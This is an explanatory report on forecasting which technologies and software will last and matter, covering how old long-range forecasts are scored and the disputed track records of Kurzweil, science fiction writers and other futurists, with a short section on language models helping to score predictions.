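# Forecasting which software and technologies will matter in ten, one hundred or one thousand years

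## What it means for a technology to last and to matter

Technology forecasting means predicting which tools, machines and methods people will use. A company does it when it picks a programming language for a system that may run for decades, and a student does it when choosing what to learn. Most forecasts look ahead ten or twenty years. A few, usually about archives, clocks or file formats, look ahead a century or a thousand years. Most old forecasts that can be checked have done badly, and many others are too vague to check.

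Some of the vagueness comes from ordinary words such as "last" and "matter". For example, SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. The sentence "SQL will still be around in 2126" may mean that somebody will still use it, that a great many people will, or that something important would break without it. A technology can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Existing, being used and mattering

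Computers use the time-zone database, which volunteers maintain, to convert between local times. According to FreeBSD's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data*, the database is an attempt to record the history and predicted future of all computer clocks that track civil time. In May 2017, Dekker (2017) sent its mailing list *proposed changes for Win32 and a improved mktime() algorithm*, and the discussion drifted to whether programmers should silence warnings from their tools. Jaakko Hyvätti objected that silencing a warning can hide a later mistake, which matters in code he hoped people would maintain for thousands of years.

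Robert Elz (2017) replied in the same thread that there had been no computer code a hundred years earlier, so it was brave to guess what might hold in a thousand years, or even two hundred. He expected anything to do with today's computers to be about as relevant by then as a fletcher, or arrow maker, is now. A few enthusiasts still want one, Elz wrote, but 99% of the world would never notice if fletchers all vanished.

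Fletchers still make arrows. The Makers Directory's *Will Sherman* describes a working arrowsmith and fletcher in the south of England who copies medieval arrows, many of them for museums. *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017) classed fletching in Britain as "currently viable", meaning that enough people practise it to teach the next generation, and arrowsmithing, the forging of arrowheads, as endangered. Armies once relied on both trades. According to the headline of Country Life's *The master arrowsmith*, without arrowsmiths there would have been no Agincourt, the English victory of 1415. Someone who predicted in 1415 that people would still be making arrows six centuries later would have been right, but would have been wrong to predict that the English army would still need them.

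Continued existence is a very low bar for a technology. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, maintained on American public radio that no species of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. The journalist Robert Krulwich, whose account appears in KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), thought he could refute this in half an hour. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and found that people still made all of them. Listeners then suggested extinct gadgets spanning hundreds of years. Kelly's *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct* lists the three that Krulwich thought strongest: the corvus, a spiked boarding bridge that Roman crews dropped on enemy ships; the ferrite cores of early computer memory; and radium suppositories. Kelly offered surviving relatives of all three,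 and Krulwich conceded. If almost every technology passes this test, a forecast that one will "still exist" in a century is almost sure to be right but gives the reader very little information.

Whether a technology has lasted also depends on where one looks. Bertram's survey covered only the United Kingdom, and it counted a craft as extinct if people there had stopped practising it within the past generation. Four of the more than 165 crafts met that definition, including cricket ball making and sieve and riddle making (a riddle is a coarse sieve). Two new makers then revived sieve and riddle making, according to NSEAD, the British association for art and design teachers.

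The claim that a technology will be widely used is stronger, and it needs a date, because use often peaks long after invention. The historian David Edgerton has argued that histories of technology confuse invention with use. Edgerton (2002), in *De la innovación al uso*, points out that the steam engine, which textbooks place around 1800, was more important in 1900, even in England. Electrification had its largest effect on American industrial productivity in the 1920s, about four decades after the innovation. A forecast made in 1880 that electricity would do little for factories would have been right about 1890 but badly wrong about 1925.

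Many people can also depend on a technology that few want to work with. The programming language COBOL dates from the late 1950s. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), run by a question-and-answer site for programmers, 1.4% of the 31,771 people who answered the question on languages hoped to work in COBOL over the following year. Yet GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's oversight office, found two critical Treasury systems, 59 and 51 years old, that run on COBOL and assembly code, which few people can still maintain. According to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025), the US Social Security Administration has estimated that upgrading its own COBOL would cost roughly $1 billion and take three years. COBOL specialists are dwindling, as fletchers are, but far more people would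 notice if the COBOL specialists vanished.

Elz's test is to consider what would happen if a thing disappeared overnight. Economists usually ask instead how much worse off people would be if they had used the best alternative all along. By that standard, wide use is weak evidence that a technology matters. Edgerton gives the example of staplers. Offices are full of them, but bureaucracy doesn't depend on them, since there are many other ways to hold paper together.

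The economist Robert Fogel applied the same reasoning to American railways. As Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* explains, he simulated the canals that Americans would have built without railways, then compared transport costs. Edgerton puts the resulting loss at a few per cent of national output in 1890, far less than most people would have guessed. The damage would surely have been severe, though, if every train had stopped one morning that year. Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) reports on two economists who reworked the problem and concluded that the railways may have contributed much more. Because economists disagree about how much railways mattered in 1890, a forecast that something "will matter" in 2126 has to specify how its importance will be measured as well as the date.

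### Function, standard and product

A forecast also needs to specify whether it expects a function, a standard or a product to last. In this report, a function is a job to be done, a standard is a shared interface, and a product is a particular implementation. For business records, the function is storing and retrieving them. The standard is SQL, which many competing databases accept, and the products include PostgreSQL, Oracle and IBM's DB2.

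A forecast about a technology can succeed or fail depending on whether it names a product, a language or a function. If somebody had predicted in 1990 that DB2 would be among the databases programmers most wanted to work with in 2025, the forecast would have failed. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 1.5% of those who answered the database question wanted to work with DB2, against 46.5% for PostgreSQL. The same forecast about SQL would have succeeded, because 35.6% wanted to work in SQL, a larger share than for any other language except Python. There was never any doubt that programmers would still want databases of some kind. The survey records what programmers want to use rather than what is in use, and a bank may go on running DB2 for decades whatever they prefer.

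A 1964 forecast held that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, cites it as too vague to judge, since "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions. It is also unclear whether the forecast was about a function or a product. As a function, it describes something that came true, because people now look up information in remote data stores all day, but as a product, one central facility, it is a poor description of the internet.

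Sometimes an object survives after something else has taken over its original job. Manufacturers still make ferrite cores, as Kelly told Krulwich, but for uses outside computing. Much of their wager depended on whether a technology is defined by the object or by its job. Kelly offered the gangplank as a substitute for the Roman corvus, but the two are the same technology only if their function is "getting from one ship to another" and the fighting is left out.

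Some software developers expect a standard to last longer than the internals of a single project. In *How long is long enough?*, a message to the developers of NTPsec, a program that synchronises computer clocks, one developer considered how many years a format for storing time should cover. For a standard such as POSIX, the common interface of Unix-like operating systems, he would prefer more than 292 years, roughly the limit of a signed 64-bit count of nanoseconds. For the internals of a single project, he would be happy with 100. He then asked whether anybody had studied how long projects actually last.

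### The vocabulary of a forecast

GAO's audits of old government computers can illustrate five terms that recur throughout the subject. In June 2019 GAO named the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them.

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast made in June 2019 about February 2025 has a horizon of five years and eight months.

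A *resolution rule* is a statement, fixed in advance, of what would make the forecast right or wrong. "The agency will have reported the modernisation complete by the end of February 2025" is a resolution rule, but "the system will be on its way out" is too vague to be one. A rule can also fail later if the measure it relies on becomes less reliable. For example, a forecast might depend on a language's place in RedMonk's *Programming Language Rankings* (2026). That ranking may now be less reliable because it draws partly on activity at Stack Overflow, and programmers have been leaving that site for AI coding assistants.

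A *base rate* is how often something happened in a comparable group of past cases. Here it is three in ten. GAO published a new list of eleven systems in July 2025. At that rate, agencies would finish about three of them by early 2031, compared with four or five under their own plans. Ten cases make a crude guide, but they give a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's optimism.

A *null model* is a simple guess that a forecast must beat to show skill. "Nothing will change" would have been right about seven of the ten systems, so a forecaster who also got seven right has shown no skill. Random guessing can also serve as a null model. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic predictions over many years, used questions with a fixed list of possible answers so that he could compare the experts with a random guesser, which he called a dart-throwing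 chimp. On a question with three possible answers, random guessing is right a third of the time on average.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gave each of the ten systems a 30% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but she would have had no idea which three agencies would finish. Good calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement. Muehlhauser gives the example of a coin toss, where anyone who gives heads a 50% chance every time will be very well calibrated.

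### Ten, one hundred and one thousand years

Many forecasts with horizons of ten to thirty years have come due, and researchers have scored large collections of them. But the evidence accumulates slowly. Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. The last were due by 2026. Researchers who do not want to wait have to use predictions from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, which seldom included probabilities or a plan for checking the results.

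Hundred-year forecasts are hard to evaluate because few people in the 1920s wrote predictions about the 2020s that were precise enough to score. None of those predictions could have covered software, because the first electronic computers date from the 1940s. COBOL, one of the oldest programming languages still in use, is less than seventy years old. Since no software has lasted a hundred years, forecasts of which software will be in use in 2126 have to rely on evidence from older technologies such as railways, or on present age alone. The Lindy effect, the idea that what has already lasted long will probably last longer, is an example of reasoning from age.

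There is no track record of any kind at a thousand years. Surviving crafts such as arrow-making show that a craft can last that long, but not what share of the crafts of 1026 did, since nobody at the time listed them. Elz allowed one exception to his scepticism, for matters such as astronomy "where things change slowly". Tidal friction is lengthening the day, and in about 1,400 years the average day will be some 33 milliseconds longer than it is now, enough to put clocks a full second out roughly every 30 days. The rules in force when Elz wrote allow at most one leap second a month, so the limit would nearly be reached by then. The lengthening of the day is a physical process that can be forecast with a short calculation. Programming languages are more like the monthly limit, which is a convention that a committee can change.

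## How to score an old technology forecast

Scoring an old forecast, in practice one with a horizon of roughly ten to fifty years, takes six steps. The scorer extracts the claim from an old book or report, decides exactly what it means, finds out what happened, allows some margin on the date, judges how hard the claim was to get right, and compares the result with a null model. Every step requires judgement, so careful scorers can reach opposite verdicts on the same forecaster.

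Muehlhauser tried to learn from past long-range forecasts and identified seven obstacles. Vague wording, missing records, unstated confidence and the lack of a baseline make the forecasts hard to score. Weak incentives, poor study design and doubtful relevance to today's forecasts limit what anyone can learn from the scores.

### From a sentence to a claim

How statements are extracted from a forecast can change the forecaster's score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements for volunteers to mark, counting this forecast as two. One volunteer marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local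 roads true, then wondered why the easy half should count separately.

Another reader pointed out that a forecaster could split a single trend, such as the improvement of computer chips, into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and algorithms. Those predictions would mostly succeed or fail together, so one lucky guess could count three times.

The scorer then has to decide what the claim meant. Muehlhauser's precise examples include a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. His vague ones include a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser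 asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would qualify. A scorer can still judge a vague forecast if every reasonable reading leads to the same score, but often the readings lead to different ones.

For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) wrote a lexicon that fixed how scorers should read vague words. Her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, commissioned by Muehlhauser, extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents. They excluded only eight as unfit to assess, some because of words like "perhaps". They also distinguished between a technology existing and being common. They counted a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, because somebody had developed one, but a forecast that flying cars would be commonplace as incorrect. A lexicon like this makes scorers agree, but they still cannot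 learn from it what a writer in 1964 meant.

### Finding out what happened

Mullins's team looked for two independent sources for each outcome and turned to experts when the sources conflicted. For food and farming, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization was often the only authority. About 15% of the verified forecasts, most of them about population, depended on a single source. The analysts also rated how much interpretation each verdict needed. For instance, to check a forecast about the share of energy that cars would use, they had to count buses and trucks as cars.

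Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Such problems are more likely at long horizons, because an agency that publishes a statistic today may have stopped publishing it or changed its definition by the time the forecast falls due.

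Mullins's team verified 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered fit to assess, or 57%, and left the others for lack of time or information. Any success rate from the study therefore covers only the forecasts the team could check. If forecasters do better on quantities that governments count every year, which are easier to check, than on new gadgets, the rate overstates their accuracy.

### The margin on the date

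Scorers allow a margin around the forecast date, since few people would call a forecast for 2000 wrong because the event came in January 2001. Mullins allowed 30% of the horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon and a three-year margin, so it passes if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000, like those in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, has a 33-year horizon and a margin of 9.9 years, so it passes if the event happens between about 1990 and 2010.

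For a horizon of *h* years, the window opens 0.7*h* years after the forecast and closes at 1.3*h*. It is 6 years wide for a ten-year forecast, about 20 for a 33-year forecast, 60 for a hundred-year forecast and 600 for a thousand-year forecast. Someone who predicted in 2026 that programmers would stop using SQL in 2126 would pass if they stopped at any time from 2096 to 2156.

One argument for a proportional margin is that uncertainty about dates grows with distance, so a miss of one year in ten seems comparable to a miss of three in thirty. But a 30% margin can be lenient over long horizons. The 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the average that year was about 370, and it reached 380 only around 2005. The forecast still passes under the 30% rule, because its 28-year horizon gives a margin of 8.4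 years.

A wider window also makes a forecast more likely to pass by luck. Suppose an invention has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever anybody predicts. A ten-year forecast passes if the invention arrives between seven and thirteen years from now. The probability of that is the chance that it has not arrived after seven years minus the chance that it has not arrived after thirteen, which is 0.97⁷ − 0.97¹³, or about 13%. For a 33-year forecast the same calculation gives about 22%. Mullins found that no time frame was more accurate than another, but because the window widens with the length of the forecast, this does not mean that the longer forecasts came equally close in years.

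Mullins made an exception for forecasts that gave a range of dates, which had to come true within that range. This can penalise forecasters for being open about their uncertainty. Someone who wrote in 1967 that something would happen "between 1995 and 2005" had ten years in which to be right, while someone who wrote "in 2000" had about twenty years.

Mullins also measured the error in years, so an event forecast for 1990 that happened in 1987 has an error of minus three. This avoids a cut-off, but an event that has not happened has no date, so an average of these errors leaves out the worst failures.

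### Confidence, difficulty and luck

Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who gets half of her predictions right. If she gave each one a 50% chance, she was perfectly calibrated, but if she gave each one a 90% chance, she was badly overconfident. The Brier score for a prediction is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. At 90% confidence she scores 0.01 on each hit and 0.81 on each miss, an average of 0.41, while at 50% she scores 0.25 every time.

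The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But it can only be calculated from probabilities, which old long-range forecasts rarely gave. At most they used words such as "possibly" and "likely", and readers differ widely on what probabilities those words mean.

Accuracy also depends on how easy the questions were. A former prediction-market trader, replying to Muehlhauser, argued that there is no single answer to how well people can forecast the long-term future. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody knows how a coin tossed then will land.

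Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore how difficult a prediction was. His instructions, in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. He repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's forecasts about 2019, and the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* also covered dates. A forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true, so a forecaster could gain marks by being vague about the date.

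One remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline from the same period. Muehlhauser suggests polling broadly educated people on the same questions or extending the earlier trend in a straight line, but hardly anyone collected such baselines at the time. Mullins compared forecasts with uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by that baseline.

Armstrong said that even a 30% success rate for Kurzweil was much higher than chance. Readers asked what the chance rate was and were told that the predictions were too varied to calculate one. One reader recalled reading Kurzweil's book in high school and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. Similar notes from enough readers would have made a good baseline.

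Muehlhauser's remaining obstacles limit what a score can teach. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to care about being right. The studies also rarely had several people or methods answer the same questions, so if trend-watchers beat experts, the trend-watchers may simply have chosen easier subjects. And a method that worked for population or energy in 1970 may not work for programming languages now.

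### Many marks for one futurist

So many people have scored Kurzweil that his record shows how much the choices matter.

| Scorer | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on his 1999 forecasts for 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, on a larger set | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's own volunteers, on the forecasts for 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the site Youtopia, on the same forecasts | 172 | 30% |
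| 34 volunteers, on the 1999 forecasts for 2019 | 105 | about 24% |
| Dan Luu, on a Wikipedia list | 59 | 7% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil reached 94% by judging 89 of the 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially so. The 86% comes from his larger tally, which counted 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as off by only a year or two. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, publicised the 86% figure and referred readers to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions.

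Dan Luu, a programmer, graded the same Wikipedia list in 2022 and judged 4 of 59 predictions (7%) correct, or 7 of 62 (11%) with borderline cases included. The list has fewer predictions than Kurzweil's tally, but that difference cannot explain most of the gap between 86% and 7%.

Much of the gap comes from how the scorers treated compound predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the part about books but marked the whole prediction wrong. He also marked wrong a prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection, would both be in wide use by 2019, because only neural networks were. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's results thought this prediction reflected well on Kurzweil, reasoning that most people in 1999 would have dismissed the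 part about neural networks.

The score was also lower because Luu left out some predictions. He thought it technically true that a $1,000 computer could perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009, but did not count that prediction because he considered the measure meaningless.

Armstrong's volunteers rated each statement "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false", and the table counts both grades of true. His nine direct volunteers called 46% of the 172 statements false or weakly false, while the Youtopia group called 57% of the same statements false. The share marked true or weakly true was 12 percentage points lower in the Youtopia group. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies.

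Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts were less accurate than his ten-year ones. Karnofsky notes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that 52% of the marks for the 2019 forecasts were "false", and that false and weakly false marks together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. He still rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", judging it too aggressive but with some notable hits.

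Luu replied that Karnofsky had misread the data. About 12% of the marks were "true", but volunteers could skip statements, so that isn't the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the marks for each statement, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

His objection is weaker than it seems. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 marked every statement, so skipping can't have distorted the total much. Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle, which leaves fewer clear failures as well as fewer clear successes. Luu's method rated only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) "false", although about half the individual marks were "false". The objection applies more to the 2013 data, because there were fewer volunteers and most marked only part of the list.

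### The dispute over futurists in general

Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, so he wanted to test the track records of thinkers who were not famous for having been right.

Holden Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, and paid the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. One reader doubted that this removed selection bias, since writers whose predictions soon looked silly may be less likely to become classic authors. Another pointed out that Asimov had also been a well-known futurologist.

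Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports the results. The team collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted hundreds of predictions. Scorers marked each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative but on trend
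4. above trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the team generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky kept only predictions with horizons of thirty years or more.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong | Share right among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
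|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky found Heinlein's correct predictions unimpressive because some of them, such as that there would be no time travel, were close to certain. He gave Heinlein a score of about 35% in his text and 32% in his table.

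He called the overall record "fine" because he thought getting about half of one's detailed, non-obvious predictions right was respectable for casual guesses. He conceded that no clear benchmark separates fine from bad. Leech concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, also to try to avoid choosing people for their successes. None did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of a 1997 book that Luu read, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10%, or 8 of 79, on the opening chapters of a 1998 book. Forecasts by others, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were too vague to score.

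Luu replied to Karnofsky and Arb in an appendix, arguing that near misses are still misses, so leaving them out inflates the score. The table shows that counting every ambiguous case as a near miss, the most this objection could justify, would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Luu accepted that all three writers would still score well above the futurists he had assessed.

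Luu's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Arb's scorers counted as correct a prediction that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could prove wrong, and a passage that only asked questions about computers in professional sport. They also gave credit for saying that existing trends, such as pollution, would become more noticeable. Luu would have left all of these out, as he did Kaku's many statements about what "may" happen. But he also left out some of Dixon's predictions because they were too easy, such as one that the big television companies would lose prime-time viewers, and this lowered Dixon's score. Arb's figures are probably too high and Luu's too low, and neither can serve as a general success rate for futurists.

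Arb offered readers a small payment for each error they found, and the replies show how much the scoring depended on context. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik launched only eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that the preceding lines described an elderly aunt living on the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people.

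The same reader challenged Arb's decision to mark one of Heinlein's predictions correct. Heinlein had predicted that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The data collector agreed that the mark was a mistake and changed it to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was simply wrong.

Arb uses difficulty ratings in place of a null model. If the ratings measured difficulty, the writers should have done worse on the predictions rated difficult, but only Heinlein did. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on them. The samples are small, but hindsight may also have affected the ratings. The scorers already knew what had happened, and a detailed prediction is easier to call "prescient" if it came true. The ratings were also unstable. Karnofsky mentions that, while he was writing, Arb downgraded a Clarke prediction about communications satellites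 from the difficult group, though Karnofsky disagreed.

Three science fiction writers forecasting thirty years or more ahead scored better than Kurzweil did forecasting twenty years ahead. Even with every ambiguous case counted as wrong, they got between 28% and 40% right, against about 24% for his 2019 forecasts. His ten-year forecasts did better, at 42% or 30% depending on which volunteers scored them. Kurzweil tied particular devices to particular years, so scorers could easily see when he was wrong. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no date, which gave them longer to come true. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the wording of predictions affects their scores than of how accuracy changes with the horizon.

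Luu also looked for people who had done better, and concluded that they understood their subjects deeply. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine checkable predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu scored them 4.5 out of 9, or between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the general direction right. Yegge's big miss was expecting languages based on Lisp, a family that dates from the 1950s, to take over.

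In memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu considered the memos uncannily accurate, but their predictions had no dates and he did not score them. His third example, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims.

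The advice to know one's subject is sensible, but this is thin evidence for it. Luu acknowledged that he picked these people from memory because they had been right, and he did not pick the futurists that way. Yegge also forecast over a shorter period than most of the others. Expertise did not stop Steve Ballmer, who later led Microsoft and had access to the same kind of information as Gates, from saying that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

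### Scoring with language models

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, too long to repeat for every pundit. In 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do part of the work. Spicer, who worked at Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, had the models extract predictions from a single newspaper article by Asimov and then score them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model's list had 15 predictions and Arb's had 14. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same score. Four of Arb's predictions were missing from the model's list, including a space station and a return to the Moon. Spicer suspected that the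 model had merged those two with other predictions about space. Armstrong's volunteers had the same problem with splitting and lumping predictions.

Spicer expected to reach about 90% agreement by giving the models more examples of Arb's scoring. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better at the extraction. But agreement with Arb only shows that a model can reproduce Arb's judgements, including the ones that Luu disputed. Models could also score the same predictions under many rules, from strict to lenient, to show readers how much a verdict depends on the rule.

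Spicer did not try to automate collecting the old texts, which had taken five of Arb's eight person-weeks. He also did not ask the models to rate the difficulty of the forecasts, which he expected to be harder. Like a human scorer, a model trained on text about smartphones has trouble judging how surprising they would have seemed in 1964.

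## What large samples of scored forecasts show

Several research teams have each scored a hundred or more forecasts using one set of rules. The two that reported a simple success rate for long-range forecasts found rates of about 45% and 35%. Samples this large also allow comparisons of subjects, time horizons and methods, although many of the comparisons have flaws.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

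In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each innovation as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

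About 45% of the list passed. The rule was fairly strict. A forecast failed even if seven experts chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", because the average was then 2.125. The highest ratings went to forecasts such as pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The lowest went to forecasts such as human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

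Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser concluded that they expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true, though the passage could also mean only that they thought most of the items were likely. He based his conclusion on their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between about 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. A forecaster who gave every item a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than answering 50% every time.

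Allowing a 30% margin on each date, Mullins counted 152 successes among 435 forecasts, or 35%. Some of her tables add up to only 147 successes, or 34%. She also scored 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, of which 12 (37.5%) succeeded. That rate isn't directly comparable with Albright's 45%, because she included the book's forecasts about population and the labour force.

Careless forecasting doesn't explain the 35%, because Muehlhauser, who chose the documents for Mullins's study, looked for serious analysis written for demanding readers such as government agencies. He also required forecasts of a future somewhat different from the present, which excluded predictions like "vacuum cleaners will continue to exist." A forecast that programmers will still use SQL in 2036 is much closer to the excluded kind. The 35% therefore measures how often predicted changes arrive roughly on time, and is a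 poor guide to how often existing tools survive.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much higher figure, an average accuracy of 0.76. The forecasts came from writers who, in the 1990s, considered how warfare would change after the collapse of the Soviet Union and described the weapons and equipment they expected by 2020. Expert assessors scored the forecasts using published sources.

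The 0.76 is an average accuracy rating, not the share of forecasts that came true. The average would have been the same if the assessors had rated every forecast about three-quarters accurate and none entirely right. Kott and Perconti also found that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had either materialised or remained promising. On Albright's scale, a forecast of a promising technology that had not arrived would have been rated "Not Yet" and counted as a failure. The gap between 0.76 and 35% is therefore partly a difference in what counts as success, and nobody has scored both sets of forecasts by the same rule.

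### Computing forecasts have done best

Albright sorted the 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other fields. The research group that produced Mullins's report had earlier scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye et al. (2013) reported in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than the others. Similarly, Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies meant to have physical effects, such as guns and missiles.

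Three studies with different samples found a difference in the same direction, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the field. They do not agree on a cause. Albright credited the steady fall in computing costs, which was already visible in 1967, while Fye et al. could not explain the difference from their data. Albright's 80% is probably based on few forecasts, since 100 innovations across nine fields average about eleven per field.

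The successful forecasts were mostly about what computers would do. "Pervasive business use of computers" was right whichever manufacturers, operating systems or languages businesses chose, and someone could have forecast it in 1967 without knowing whether COBOL would last ten years or sixty. The record of computing forecasts is therefore encouraging for predicting what computers will do, but it is hardly evidence that anyone can predict which software will do it.

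### Accuracy at longer horizons

In 2013, Fye et al. tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Five years later, Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. But the 2013 sample included forecasts of less than ten years and Mullins's did not, so a fall in accuracy over the first few years would appear only in the earlier study.

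The margin on the date also hides some of the decline, because it widens with the horizon and so makes a guess more likely to succeed. Mullins estimated how often an uninformed guess would succeed by assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the longest horizon in her data (36 years) plus the largest error she allowed (23 years). For a horizon of *h* years, the window for success is 1 + 0.6*h* years wide. A guess about ten years ahead has a 7-year window and a 12% chance of success (7/59). At 33 years ahead, the window is 20.8 years and the chance is 35%.

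| Horizon | Forecasts that succeeded | Success rate | Success rate of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

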